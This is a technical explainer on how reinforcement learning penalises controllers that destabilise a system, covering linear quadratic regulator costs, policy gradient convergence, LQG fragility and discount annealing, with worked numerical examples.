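# Infinite and very large penalties for destabilising controllers in reinforcement learning

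## Feedback control, instability and the cost of failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers can use it to find a controller, the rule by which a robot, an aircraft or a cooling plant responds to what its sensors measure. Some controllers the program tries will make the machine unstable, so that small errors grow until it falls over, hits a stop or has to shut down. The designer must decide how heavily to penalise these failures. The failure penalty may be infinite, large but finite, or only the loss of whatever the trial would have earned had it continued. This choice affects how strongly the program avoids instability and how much it can learn from failed trials.

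### Feedback and the closed loop

The usual textbook example is a pole on a cart. A hinge joins the foot of the pole to the cart, and a motor pushes the cart left or right along a short track. Without the right pushes, the pole falls. In principle, an engineer who knew the machine and every future disturbance exactly could work out the whole sequence of pushes in advance. The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording compares this to balancing a broom in the palm of the hand with closed eyes, which is basically impossible. The workable method is feedback, which means measuring the angle of the pole and using the measurement to determine the push.

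The state of the system is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For the cart and pole, these are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The action is the force on the cart. The controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, turns the state into an action. The action changes the state, the controller responds to the new state, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the system and its controller together the closed loop.

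Feedback can correct unforeseen errors, but it can also cause instability if engineers use it badly. Caltech's online summary of the subject lists this drawback alongside the advantages.

### Stability

Suppose that a single number x describes the error, say the lean of the pole in degrees, and that the controller acts once per time step. A simple model is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

where a is the factor by which the error changes in one step if nothing intervenes, u(t) is the action, b is the effect of one unit of action, and w(t) is random noise. The controller u(t) = -k x(t) pushes against the error in proportion to its size, and the number k is its gain. Substituting the controller into the model gives the closed loop:

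x(t+1) = (a - bk) x(t) + w(t)

Without noise, the error after t steps is the starting error times (a - bk) to the power t. It shrinks towards zero if a - bk is strictly between -1 and 1, and grows without limit if a - bk is less than -1 or greater than 1. With noise, the error never settles at zero, but if the closed loop is stable its variance levels off at σ²/(1 - (a - bk)²), where σ² is the noise variance. If a - bk is at most -1 or at least 1, the variance grows without limit.

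The table follows a lean of 1° for a = 1.2 and b = 1, without noise.

| Gain k | a - bk | Size of lean after 10 steps | First step with a lean above 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.2° | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6° | 27 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.001° | never |
| 2.1 | -0.9 | 0.35° | never |
| 2.5 | -1.3 | 13.8° | 10 |

Gains between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilise the pole. A gain of 0.1 pushes in the right direction but too weakly to stabilise it. A gain of 2.5 pushes too hard. It turns a lean of 1° to the right into one of 1.3° to the left, then 1.69° to the right, and the pole falls sooner than it would with no controller.

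Most machines need several numbers to describe their state. Then x and u are lists of numbers, a and b become matrices A and B, the controller is u = -Kx with a matrix of gains K, and the closed-loop matrix is A - BK. For the cart and pole, K is a row of four gains, one for each number in the state. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular combination of the state's components (a complex eigenvalue adds a rotation). The largest absolute eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, replaces |a - bk|, and the system is stable exactly when it is strictly below one. Tu and Recht (2017) state this condition in *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* for the systems they study.

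*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) gives an example based loosely on the cooling of a data centre. Three heat sources stand in a row, each with its own cooling device. In one step, each source's temperature becomes 1.01 times its old value plus 0.01 times the temperature of each neighbour. Without cooling, the eigenvalues are about 1.024, 1.010 and 0.996. The largest dominates in the long run, so the temperatures roughly double every 29 steps. A controller that cools each source by a tenth of its temperature at every step lowers all three eigenvalues by 0.1, which makes the system stable. The margin for error is small, though, and Recht points out that a method which estimates one of the 1.01 coefficients as less than 1 may treat that source as stable and cool it less.

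Deviations grow without limit only in the linear model. In practice, a falling pole stops when it hits something, and an operator presses the emergency button before that. Designers therefore usually define failure as exceeding a set limit. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a standard simulation for testing learning programs, a trial ends if the pole leans more than 12° from vertical or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. In the current version, a trial that stays within both limits ends at a time limit of 500 steps, which does not count as failure.

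### The linear quadratic cost

Stability sorts controllers into two groups and does not rank those within a group. For that, engineers need a cost. The best-studied one belongs to the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, the problem of controlling a linear system at the least total of squared state and squared action. At every step the designer charges for the distance of the state from its target and for the effort of the action, squares both, weights them, and adds up the charges over unlimited time. In symbols, and in the form that *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) uses, the cost of a controller K is

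C(K) = E [ Σ ( x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t) ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … without end, with u(t) = -K x(t)

Q and R are weight matrices, and E is the average over random starting states. When the state and the action are single numbers, the cost of one step is q x² + r u². With both weights at 1 and a gain of 0.7, a lean of 2° produces an action of -1.4, and the cost of the step is 4 + 1.96 = 5.96.

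The designer chooses the weights. In the cooling example, Recht sets Q to the identity matrix and R to 1,000 times the identity, which penalises power use heavily and so favours light cooling. He calls designing cost functions something of an art form.

An engineer who knows A and B can compute the best controller directly. Recht gives the formula

K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹ BᵀMA

in which the matrix M solves the Riccati equation:

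M = Q + AᵀMA - (AᵀMB)(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹(BᵀMA)

The equation can have more than one solution, and the right one is where every eigenvalue of A - BK is below 1 in absolute value. For the pole in the table, with both weights at 1, M is about 1.95 and the best gain is about 0.79, which shrinks the error to 41% of its size at each step.

The cost C(K) suits a system that starts with a random error and then runs undisturbed. If noise arrives at every step, even the best controller keeps incurring cost, so the total is infinite whatever the gain. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the long-run average cost per step, which separates good controllers from bad ones even with noise.

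### Learning from trials

Reinforcement learning is used when the engineer does not know A and B, or when the machine is not linear. Recht describes the field as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The learner chooses a controller and runs it for a number of steps, on a simulator or a real machine. Each run, called a rollout, returns a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions, and a reward for each step. The learner may use everything from earlier rollouts to choose the next controller, and aims to find a good controller in few rollouts.

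Policy gradient methods change the controller's parameters, such as the gains in K, in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. One way to estimate this direction is to run the controller with a small random change to the gains, then run it again with the opposite change. The difference between the two costs shows which way to move and how steeply the cost falls. Recht traces this kind of random search to Rastrigin, whose main example was an inverted pendulum, a pole that must be kept upright.

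Control engineers usually minimise a cost, while reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Tu and Recht, for instance, write the LQR reward for a single step as -(xᵀQx + uᵀRu). A failure penalty of 100 is a reward of -100, and an infinite cost is a reward of minus infinity.

Many methods also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting simplifies the mathematics, because bounded rewards then add up to a finite total even over unlimited time. It also makes a distant failure count less than a near one. With γ = 0.98, a penalty of 100 incurred 100 steps from now counts as about 13 today.

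### Three meanings of an infinite penalty

Researchers use the phrase "infinite cost", or something close to it, for three different things.

One kind of infinite penalty follows from the definition of the cost, not from a designer's choice. Under a destabilising controller, the LQR cost of each step keeps growing, so the total over unlimited time is infinite. Tsiamis and colleagues remark that the long-run average cost is also "not even finite" for gains that fail to stabilise the system. A simulator that stops after a fixed number of steps still returns a finite total, though it can be very large. If the pole in the table starts with a lean of 1° and has no controller, then at a weight of 1 the first 10 steps cost about 85 in total and the first 100 about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

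Researchers also use infinity as a score when they evaluate learning methods. Tu and Recht compared several ways of learning a controller, and gave a method a score of +∞ when it produced an unstable one. They could check stability because they had built the simulated system and knew its true matrices. Researchers report such a score to readers but never give it to the learning program, so the program cannot respond to it.

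In other work, the penalty is part of the feedback from which the program learns, and it is normally finite. The designer may attach a large penalty to failure, or may end the trial so that the program collects no more reward. By default, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* gives a reward of +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls too far. A controller that fails at step 40 scores 40, while a successful one scores 500, so the only penalty for failing is the 460 points of lost reward. Another setting gives a reward of 0 at every ordinary step and -1 at failure. Without discounting, failures at step 40 and step 400 then receive the same score. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about -0.68 and -0.02 at the start of the trial, so delaying failure improves the score.

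These meanings are easy to confuse. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) lists an infinite cost that Tu and Recht assigned to destabilising controllers in the same paragraph as the large numbers that other researchers fed back to robots during learning. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence, because a method's infinite score in a comparison reflects how often the method fails, not how it would have behaved if it had received infinity as a cost.

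A severe penalty should keep a learner away from instability, but it may also deprive the learner of information from the failure. The gains 0.1 and 2.5 in the table both let the pole fall, but the first has to rise above 0.2 and the second has to come down below 2.2. The trajectories show the difference, because the pole drifts steadily to one side at the smaller gain and swings back and forth ever more widely at the larger one. A fixed penalty gives both trials the same score. A reward of +1 per step would score them 27 and 10, which ranks them but does not show that they need opposite corrections. According to Marco and colleagues, researchers typically discard the data from an unstable controller and substitute a large number chosen by rule of thumb. How large does that number have to be before the learner reliably avoids failure, and how much information does the learner lose when it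 receives only that number?

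## Theory: why an unstable linear controller has infinite cost, and what this does to learning

A linear system with a single gain is enough to show why an unstable controller has infinite cost in LQR, what that cost prevents, and why a learner cannot rely on it alone.

### A worked example with one gain

Take one heat source from Recht's cooling example and ignore its neighbours. Let x be the temperature error and u the cooling action:

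x(t+1) = 1.01 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = -k x(t)

The noise w has variance 1. The gain k is the fraction of the error that the controller removes at each step. Dividing Recht's weights by 1,000 changes no ranking and gives a state weight of 0.001 and an action weight of 1, so each step costs (0.001 + k²)x². Multiplying 0.001 + k² by the variance at which x settles gives the long-run average cost per step:

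J(k) = (0.001 + k²) / (1 - (1.01 - k)²), for k strictly between 0.01 and 2.01

For any other k, J(k) is infinite.

| Gain k | Closed-loop factor 1.01 - k | J(k) | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | infinite | none |
| 0.0101 | 0.9999 | 5.5 | -55,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.070 | -5.0 |
| 0.0425 | 0.9675 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.064 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | -0.99 | 201 | 20,200 |

The best gain is about 0.0425. Cost rises slowly on either side, then very steeply near the two edges of the stable range.

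The fraction is the sum of a geometric series that converges only if the closed-loop factor is between -1 and 1. At k = 0 the series diverges, but the fraction equals about -0.05, which would make the uncontrolled system look better than the best controller. A program that uses the fraction to compute costs therefore has to check stability first and assign infinite cost to unstable controllers.

### Short trials can favour an unstable controller

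The finite cost of a real trial can rank controllers in the wrong order. Suppose that the temperature error starts at zero and the learner averages the cost over the steps of one trial. The expected results are:

| Gain k | 20 steps | 100 steps | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unstable) | 0.012 | 0.110 | infinite |
| 0.0425 (best) | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

Over 20 steps, doing nothing has a lower total cost than the best controller. The uncontrolled error has had little time to grow (its typical size at step 20 is about 4.9, against 3.4 under the best controller), and doing nothing incurs no penalty for cooling. Beyond about 44 steps, the best controller has the lower total cost.

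More trials of the same length would not help. The gain with the lowest expected 20-step cost is about 0.007, which is unstable because it is below the limit of 0.01. A learner that minimised this cost perfectly would therefore choose a controller that eventually fails. With 100 steps, the gain with the lowest expected cost is about 0.033, which is stable. An infinite penalty for instability would rule out the gain of 0.007 only if the learner could detect the instability, and nothing in 20 steps of data looks like a failure.

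### The cost and its gradient

With several gains, a learner needs a direction in which to change all of them at once. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed what happens when it follows the gradient of the cost. They used the total cost C(K), for a system that runs without noise from a random starting state. For a stabilising K it is

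C(K) = E [ x(0)ᵀ P x(0) ], where P = Q + KᵀRK + (A - BK)ᵀ P (A - BK)

The matrix P gives the cost from each starting state. The equation for P splits that cost into the cost of the first step and the cost from the next state onward. With one gain and a starting error of variance 1, C(k) is the same fraction as J(k), so the numbers in the first table apply here too.

The gradient is

∇C(K) = 2 G S, where G = (R + BᵀPB)K - BᵀPA and S = E [ Σ x(t)x(t)ᵀ ]

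G measures how far K is from the best response to its own cost matrix P, and is zero at the optimum. S is the sum of the squared states along the trajectory. At k = 0.02, G is about -0.050 and S is about 50, which gives the slope of -5.0. Near the edge of the stable range, errors die away so slowly that S becomes very large, reaching about 5,000 at k = 0.0101.

Following a gradient downhill can fail in general, since the search may stop in a valley that is not the lowest. The usual protection is convexity, which would mean that the cost at a point between two controllers never exceeds the larger of their two costs. The LQR cost lacks this property because the set of stabilising gains is itself not convex. Fazel and colleagues give an example in which A and B are both the 3 × 3 identity matrix:

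K₁ = [1, 0, -10; -1, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1] and K₂ = [1, -10, 0; 0, 1, 0; -1, 0, 1]

(Semicolons separate the rows.) Either controller removes any error completely within three steps, but averaging two such controllers can produce an unstable one. Here, the average has closed-loop eigenvalues of 0 and about ±2.24, so errors more than double at each step.

### Gradient domination

Descent works despite this because the cost has another property, gradient domination. Fazel and colleagues prove that every stabilising K satisfies

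C(K) - C(K*) ≤ λ ‖∇C(K)‖², with λ = ‖S*‖ / (μ² σ(R))

Here K* is the best controller, S* is its S matrix, and σ(R) is the smallest singular value of R. The number μ is the smallest singular value of E[x(0)x(0)ᵀ], and is positive only if the random starting states cover every direction. The inequality implies that the gradient is large at any controller whose cost is far above the optimum, so a point with zero gradient must be optimal. In the cooling example λ is about 15.7, so once the gradient is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, the cost is within 0.0016 of the best possible.

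The proof compares K with K* at each state along the trajectory of K*, by calculating how much taking one action from K* and then returning to K would reduce the cost. These reductions add up to exactly C(K) - C(K*). Each is at most a quadratic expression in G, and G is small whenever the gradient is small.

Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, points out that the inequality holds for all stabilising gains in discrete time but not in continuous time. His counterexample is the continuous-time system dx/dt = u with u = -kx, where both cost weights are 1 and x starts at 1. Every positive k stabilises the system, and the cost is (1 + k²)/(2k). As k grows, the cost rises without limit but its slope approaches only 1/2, so descent from a very large gain is slow. If the controller instead acts once every h seconds, gains above 2/h are unstable, and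 the cost and its slope both go to infinity as k approaches 2/h. The steep rise in cost near the edge of the stable set thus helps descent, because the gradient is large wherever the cost is large.

### Why descent stays stable, and why the starting cost matters

The cost's rise to infinity at the edge of the stable range also makes it hard to choose a step size. Gradient descent replaces K by K - η∇C(K), where η is the step size. Standard proofs assume that the curvature of the cost has an upper limit, but a cost that reaches infinity at a finite distance has no such limit. In the cooling example, a step size of 0.001 is reasonable at k = 0.02, where it moves the gain to 0.025. At k = 0.0101, the same step size moves the gain to 55, far beyond the stable range.

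Fazel and colleagues deal with this by showing that a controller of known cost has a neighbourhood of other stabilising controllers around it. S changes only moderately as long as the change in the gains is no larger than

σ(Q) μ / ( 4 C(K) ‖B‖ (‖A - BK‖ + 1) )

The cost is in the denominator, so the neighbourhood shrinks as the cost rises. In the example, the formula allows a change of 0.0018 at k = 0.02 and 0.000023 at k = 0.0101. The true distances to the nearest unstable gain are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the guarantee is conservative, but the allowed change correctly shrinks as the gain approaches instability.

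A step of the permitted size cannot leave the stable set because the cost grows without bound at the set's boundary. If the step were lengthened gradually from zero, the controller would have to pass through stabilising controllers of arbitrarily high cost before becoming unstable. But up to the permitted step size, every stabilising controller it passes through costs no more than the one the step started from. The step therefore ends inside the stable set and at a lower cost. The next step starts from this better controller, so a step size small enough for the initial cost C(K₀) remains small enough throughout.

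Gradient descent needs more updates when the initial controller has a high cost. From k = 0.0101, one update with a step size of one millionth raises the gain to 0.065 and lowers the cost from 5.5 to 0.049. Close to the optimum, the slope is so much smaller that the same step size needs about 21,000 updates to halve the remaining distance. The general bound on the number of gradient steps is a polynomial in the initial cost, C(K₀).

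Methods that rescale the gradient are less affected by a high starting cost. In the Gauss-Newton method, the strongest that Fazel and colleagues analyse, the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the starting cost. With one gain and a full step, the update sets k to 1.01P/(1 + P). Starting from k = 0.0101, six updates reduce the cost to about 0.75, 0.28, 0.13, 0.073, 0.050 and 0.044 in turn. The last is within 0.001 of the optimum, which the theorem guarantees only after 135 updates. However, the method needs P and B, which a learner without a model does not have.

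### Estimating the gradient from trials

Without a model, the learner has to estimate the gradient from rollouts. In the procedure that Fazel and colleagues analyse, it adds a random change U of fixed size r to the gains, runs the changed controller for a limited number of steps, and multiplies the measured cost by U and by a constant divided by r². The average of these products over many rollouts approximates the gradient. Fazel and colleagues prove that descent with these estimates reaches any desired accuracy ε with high probability if the number of rollouts, their length and 1/r are all large enough. The sufficient values are again polynomials in C(K₀).

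Near the edge of the stable range, each of these requirements is severe in the cooling example:

- **Rollout length.** A rollout that starts from a random error and has no further noise must last about 70 steps to collect 99% of its cost at the best gain. At k = 0.02 it must last about 230 steps, and at k = 0.0101 about 23,000.
- **Size of the change.** At k = 0.0101 a change of 0.001 makes half the trials unstable. To keep every trial stable, r must be below 0.0001.
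- **Number of rollouts.** With r = 0.00005, a single estimate of the slope is either about +73,500 or about -220,000, even if the learner measures each cost exactly. The true slope is -55,000. Any one estimate has an even chance of being the positive one, which points towards instability. The average has the wrong sign only if more than three estimates in four are positive.

Subtracting the costs of two opposite changes removes most of this scatter. However, both trials must begin from the same random starting state, which a simulator can arrange but a real machine usually cannot. In *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2024) describe how methods without such pairs have come to need fewer cost evaluations. For a permitted error ε, the original analysis needed a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic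 factors, and a later one needed 1/ε². Their own method needs 1/ε, so halving the permitted error doubles the number of evaluations instead of multiplying it by 16, as in the original analysis. The method adds noise to the action at one randomly chosen step of the trial and reduces the step size over time. The result applies to discounted costs with a discount factor close to 1, and guarantees success with a fixed probability of a little under 4/5.

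Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, obtain the same 1/ε rate and let the user choose any probability of success with little extra work. Their learner updates the controller after only a few interactions with the system, so each estimate is very noisy. They prove that, with high probability, every controller along the way is stable, which some earlier analyses of such methods assumed. To do this, they make each update too small to leave the neighbourhood known to be stable, then bound the chance that many unlucky updates together push the cost above a fixed level. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) presents a method that saves data by reusing one dataset for every update, whereas comparable methods collect new data each time.

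Errors in the gradient can also be systematic, for example when a simulator is inaccurate or a trial stops too early. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, show that for continuous-time LQR, gradient descent tolerates any kind of error below a certain size and ends near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the size of the errors. Larger errors may drive the controller out of the stable set, so the infinite cost is a reliable barrier only when the gradient estimate is reasonably accurate.

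### Starting states that hide an instability

The barrier also depends on where the trials start. All the guarantees above assume that μ is positive, meaning that the starting states vary in every direction. *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (Liu, 2026) shows that without this assumption, for some systems and some stabilising initial controllers, the controller reaches the edge of the stable set after a finite amount of descent, while its cost falls the whole way. The result is for continuous-time systems, which are stable when every eigenvalue of A - BK has a negative real part, and for descent that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

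Near the edge of stability, one pattern of motion dies away very slowly. Liu writes the cost as a bounded part plus a term proportional to s²/y, where y is the remaining stability margin and s is how strongly the starting states set off this pattern. If s stays fixed, the term goes to infinity as y goes to zero, so the cost acts as a barrier against instability. But changing the gains also changes the pattern. In Liu's example, which has two state variables and starting states that vary in only one of them, s shrinks in proportion to y. The term therefore shrinks too, and the approaching instability adds almost nothing to the cost. The same thing happens after small changes to the system or the initial gains, so the result doesn't depend on an exact choice of either.

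Slight variation of the starting states in the missing directions restores the barrier only weakly. If the added variance is ε, the smallest margin during descent is proportional to √ε in the cases Liu analyses, so reducing the variance to a hundredth reduces the margin to a tenth. If an engineer always starts a robot from nearly the same posture, the infinite cost may therefore give less protection than expected from the theory for well-spread starts. Fazel and colleagues note that random disturbances during the trial can supply the missing variation.

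### A finite cost does not guarantee a safety margin

Even with well-spread starts, the infinite cost separates controllers that stabilise the system under test from those that do not. A controller with a finite cost may still be very close to instability. With k = 0.0101, the cooling example has a finite cost of 5.5, but the loop is unstable if the cooling device delivers 2% less than expected.

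The best LQR controller tolerates large changes in its gains. In continuous time it remains stable if every gain is multiplied by any number above one half. In the cooling example the best gain could fall to about a quarter of its value, or rise 47-fold, before the system became unstable. The controller has these margins because it is optimal and has access to the whole state.

LQR's guaranteed stability margins disappear when the controller has only noisy, partial measurements. Control engineers call this problem linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. The optimal solution estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the system with the incoming measurements, and then applies the LQR gains to the estimate. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that these controllers have no guaranteed margins.

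Doyle's example has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v

The controller sees only y, and w and v are noise. Suppose that the real effect of the action is m times what the designer assumed. The web post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra. Its two conditions for stability confine m to a narrow range:

1 - (d + f - 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

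Here f grows with the weight on the state and d with the strength of w. If f and d are both 10,000, an actuator one part in a million stronger than expected makes the optimal controller unstable. With the same f and full access to the state, the LQR controller is stable for every m of at least 0.0004.

Raising the state weight to punish deviations more severely makes f larger and the margin smaller. A larger penalty for errors on the assumed system cannot replace a requirement that the controller also work on slightly different systems.

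Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether a learned controller has the same weakness. They converted Doyle's example to discrete time and searched over four controller parameters, with 30,000 random starts and 100 gradient steps from each. To save computing time, they calculated costs and gradients exactly rather than estimating them from trials. The best controller cost 8.3% more than the optimum. It tolerated values of m between 0.963 and 1.011, so a 2% increase in the effect of the action would destabilise it. Such a controller could do very well in a simulator but fail on the real machine, or work on one robot but fail on another of the same model. To remedy this, they disturbed the action at random during training, which widened the margins but somewhat reduced performance.

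Doyle showed that no margin holds for all LQG problems, but a particular LQG controller need not be fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much modelling error a given controller can tolerate. Fragility still makes learning harder. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the excess cost of any method that learns a controller from a fixed set of recorded trials. The bound is high when small errors in some model parameters badly degrade the controller and the recorded data contain little information about those parameters. Variants of Doyle's example can meet both conditions, and learning then requires far more data.

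### The need for a stabilising start

All these methods also need a stable controller to start from, because the cost is infinite everywhere outside the stable range and there is no gradient to follow. In the cooling example, k = 0 is much closer to the stable range than k = -5, but both have infinite cost. Li and Xie write that "nothing can be said about the stochastic gradient once the policy becomes unstable", and therefore assume that the first controller is stable. Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues make the same assumption and call it mild.

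Assuming a stabilising initial controller is mild if the system is stable without control, because K = 0 is then a valid start. For an unstable system that nobody has modelled, finding such a controller may be the hardest part of the job. Fazel and colleagues suspect that the assumption is inherent to local search, and suggest replacing the infinite horizon with a finite one, which gives every controller a finite cost. The horizon must be long enough, because descent can otherwise lead to an unstable controller. In the cooling example, a horizon of 20 steps would lead to the unstable gain of 0.007.

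Learning is harder still when the controller receives only partial measurements of the state. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, note that gradient domination fails for the usual form of LQG controller, and that the stabilising controllers may form two separate regions. Under some conditions, they recover gradient domination by letting the controller act on a record of recent measurements and actions. Their method must still start from a stabilising controller, which they find by discounting future costs heavily at first and then gradually less.

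## Theory: keeping the cost finite while searching for a stable controller

A learner that starts without a stabilising controller can change the cost. If it discounts future costs heavily enough, even a destabilising controller has a finite cost, which gives the learner a gradient to follow. The learner can then reduce the discounting in stages until it is solving the original problem. Other methods keep the cost finite by shortening the trial, or keep it manageable by taking its logarithm.

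### Discounting as damping

With a discount factor γ, the cost of a controller K is

C_γ(K) = E [ Σ γ^t ( x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t) ) ], with u(t) = -Kx(t)

Now define a rescaled state z(t) = γ^(t/2) x(t). Without noise, x(t+1) = (A - BK)x(t), so the rescaled state follows

z(t+1) = √γ (A - BK) z(t)

The discounted cost of x equals the undiscounted cost of z. Discounting by γ therefore has the same effect on the cost as multiplying the closed-loop matrix A - BK by √γ. If this matrix has spectral radius ρ, the discounted cost is finite when √γ ρ < 1, or equivalently when γ < 1/ρ². Every controller meets this condition if γ is small enough.

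The same condition shows that a fixed discount factor can remove the infinite penalty on slow instability. At γ = 0.99, any controller with a spectral radius below about 1.005 has a finite cost, including the slightly unstable ones. In the cooling example with one heat source, doing nothing has a finite cost at every γ below 0.98.

### Discount annealing

Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, built a search on this equivalence and called it discount annealing. Fazel and colleagues had left open how policy gradients could find a first stabilising controller. An earlier method by Lamperski also alternated between improving the controller and reducing the damping, but came with no bound on the number of steps. Discount annealing works as follows:

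1. Set K to zero and choose γ below 1/ρ(A)², so that doing nothing has a finite cost.
2. Improve K by policy gradient until its discounted cost is close to the lowest possible at this γ.
3. Hold K fixed and raise γ until the cost of K is between 2.5 and 8 times what it was.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until γ reaches 1, then improve K once more on the undiscounted cost.

The limits of 2.5 and 8 are only convenient choices. The lower one guarantees progress, and the upper one keeps K away from the edge of the new stable range, where a gradient step has to be tiny.

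In step 3, the learner may try a value of γ at which K has infinite cost. Perdomo and colleagues therefore cap the evaluation so that it returns the smaller of the cost and a fixed ceiling. Here a finite number can replace infinity without loss, because the search only requires a check that the cost is above its upper limit.

### A worked example

Take a system whose error triples at every step if nothing intervenes:

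x(t+1) = 3x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = -kx(t) and both cost weights equal to 1

Gains between 2 and 4 stabilise the system. At discount factor γ, the best gain is k = 3γM/(1 + γM), where M is the positive solution of γM² + (1 - 10γ)M - 1 = 0. M is also the discounted cost of that gain when the starting error has variance 1. A gain of zero has a finite cost only if γ is below 1/9, so the search can start at γ = 0.1.

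| Round | γ | Cost of the gain from the previous round | Best gain at this γ | Its cost | Closed-loop factor 3 - k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10.0 (zero gain) | 0.72 | 3.16 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 1.49 | 5.46 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 38.0 | 2.27 | 7.82 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 13.1 | 2.70 | 9.11 | 0.30 |

The first two gains leave the real system unstable, but the third stabilises it, although the learner has never evaluated the undiscounted cost. This gain's cost at γ = 1 is only 1.7 times its cost at γ = 0.40, so the learner can move directly to the original problem.

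It could also raise γ almost to the point where the cost becomes infinite. Setting γ to 0.19 in round 2 and 0.47 in round 3 gives closed-loop factors of 1.44 and 0.62, slightly better than in the table. But these jumps multiply the cost of the existing gain by 37 and 32, and each round then starts very close to the edge of its stable range.

Solving one heavily discounted problem may not give the learner a stabilising controller. In this example the best discounted gain stabilises the real system only if γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29, and for those values of γ doing nothing has infinite cost. Changing the cost weights does not help in general. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for a system with two state variables, one of which doubles at each step without control. For any weights, and any γ at which doing nothing has a finite cost, they can choose a matrix B such that the system is controllable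 but the best discounted controller leaves it unstable. This can happen when the action has so little effect that controlling the error costs more than the discounted error itself.

*Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) gives a numerical example in continuous time. Without control, the fastest-growing pattern in the average motion has a growth rate of about 5.9 per unit of time. The best controller for the paper's heavily discounted problem only reduces this rate to about 3.2.

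### How quickly the discount can be removed

The search cannot stall at some γ below 1. Discounting only lowers costs, so the best discounted cost is never above the best undiscounted one, C*. The controller at the end of step 2 therefore always has a cost below a fixed ceiling, and a controller with limited cost has some margin of stability to spare. This margin lets γ rise by at least a fixed percentage in each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most

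64 (C*)⁴ log(1/γ₀)

where γ₀ is the starting discount factor. The bound is very loose. In the worked example it allows about a million rounds, and the table needs four.

They also tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with the full nonlinear equations. Each round took 200 gradient steps, and the learner averaged 5,000 rollouts of 50 simulated seconds at each step. None of the 20 runs needed more than nine rounds. When the training rollouts started as far as 0.7 from the upright position (measured across all four state variables), the final controllers recovered from any start within about 0.77. The exact LQR controller for the linearised system recovered from any start within 0.70.

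For a nonlinear system, however, discounting and damping are not equivalent, so the simulator has to multiply the state by √γ after every step. This may be impossible on a physical machine. The guarantee also covers only starting states near the target. When training rollouts started about 0.75 from the target, some damped trajectories still diverged to infinity. This left the gradient undefined, and the search could not continue.

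Later methods calculate how far γ can rise instead of searching for it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, give a rule that is easy to derive for one gain. Let f be the closed-loop factor, q the state weight and r the action weight, with a starting error of variance 1. Then

C_γ(k) = (q + rk²)/(1 - γf²) ≥ q/(1 - γf²)

so γf² is at most 1 - q/C_γ(k). The cost is still finite at a new discount factor γ′ if

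γ′ < γ ( 1 + q/(C_γ(k) - q) )

After the first round of the example, with a cost of 3.16, the rule allows γ to rise from 0.1 to 0.146, which is below the true limit of 0.192. A learner that only has rollouts must estimate the cost, so Zhang and colleagues use enough rollouts to bring the estimate within 50% of the true cost, then put twice the estimate into the rule. This lowers the permitted γ to about 0.119, but with high probability the learner never tries a controller at a γ where the controller's cost is infinite. If the learner takes 90% of each permitted increase and solves each round almost exactly, their bound for the example is about 69 rounds.

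Zhang and Jia use a similar rule for systems in which the noise grows with the state and the action. They discount the cost by exp(-2αt) and lower α to zero in steps. The largest allowed decrease in α is inversely proportional to the current cost, and the designer chooses how much the cost may rise at each step.

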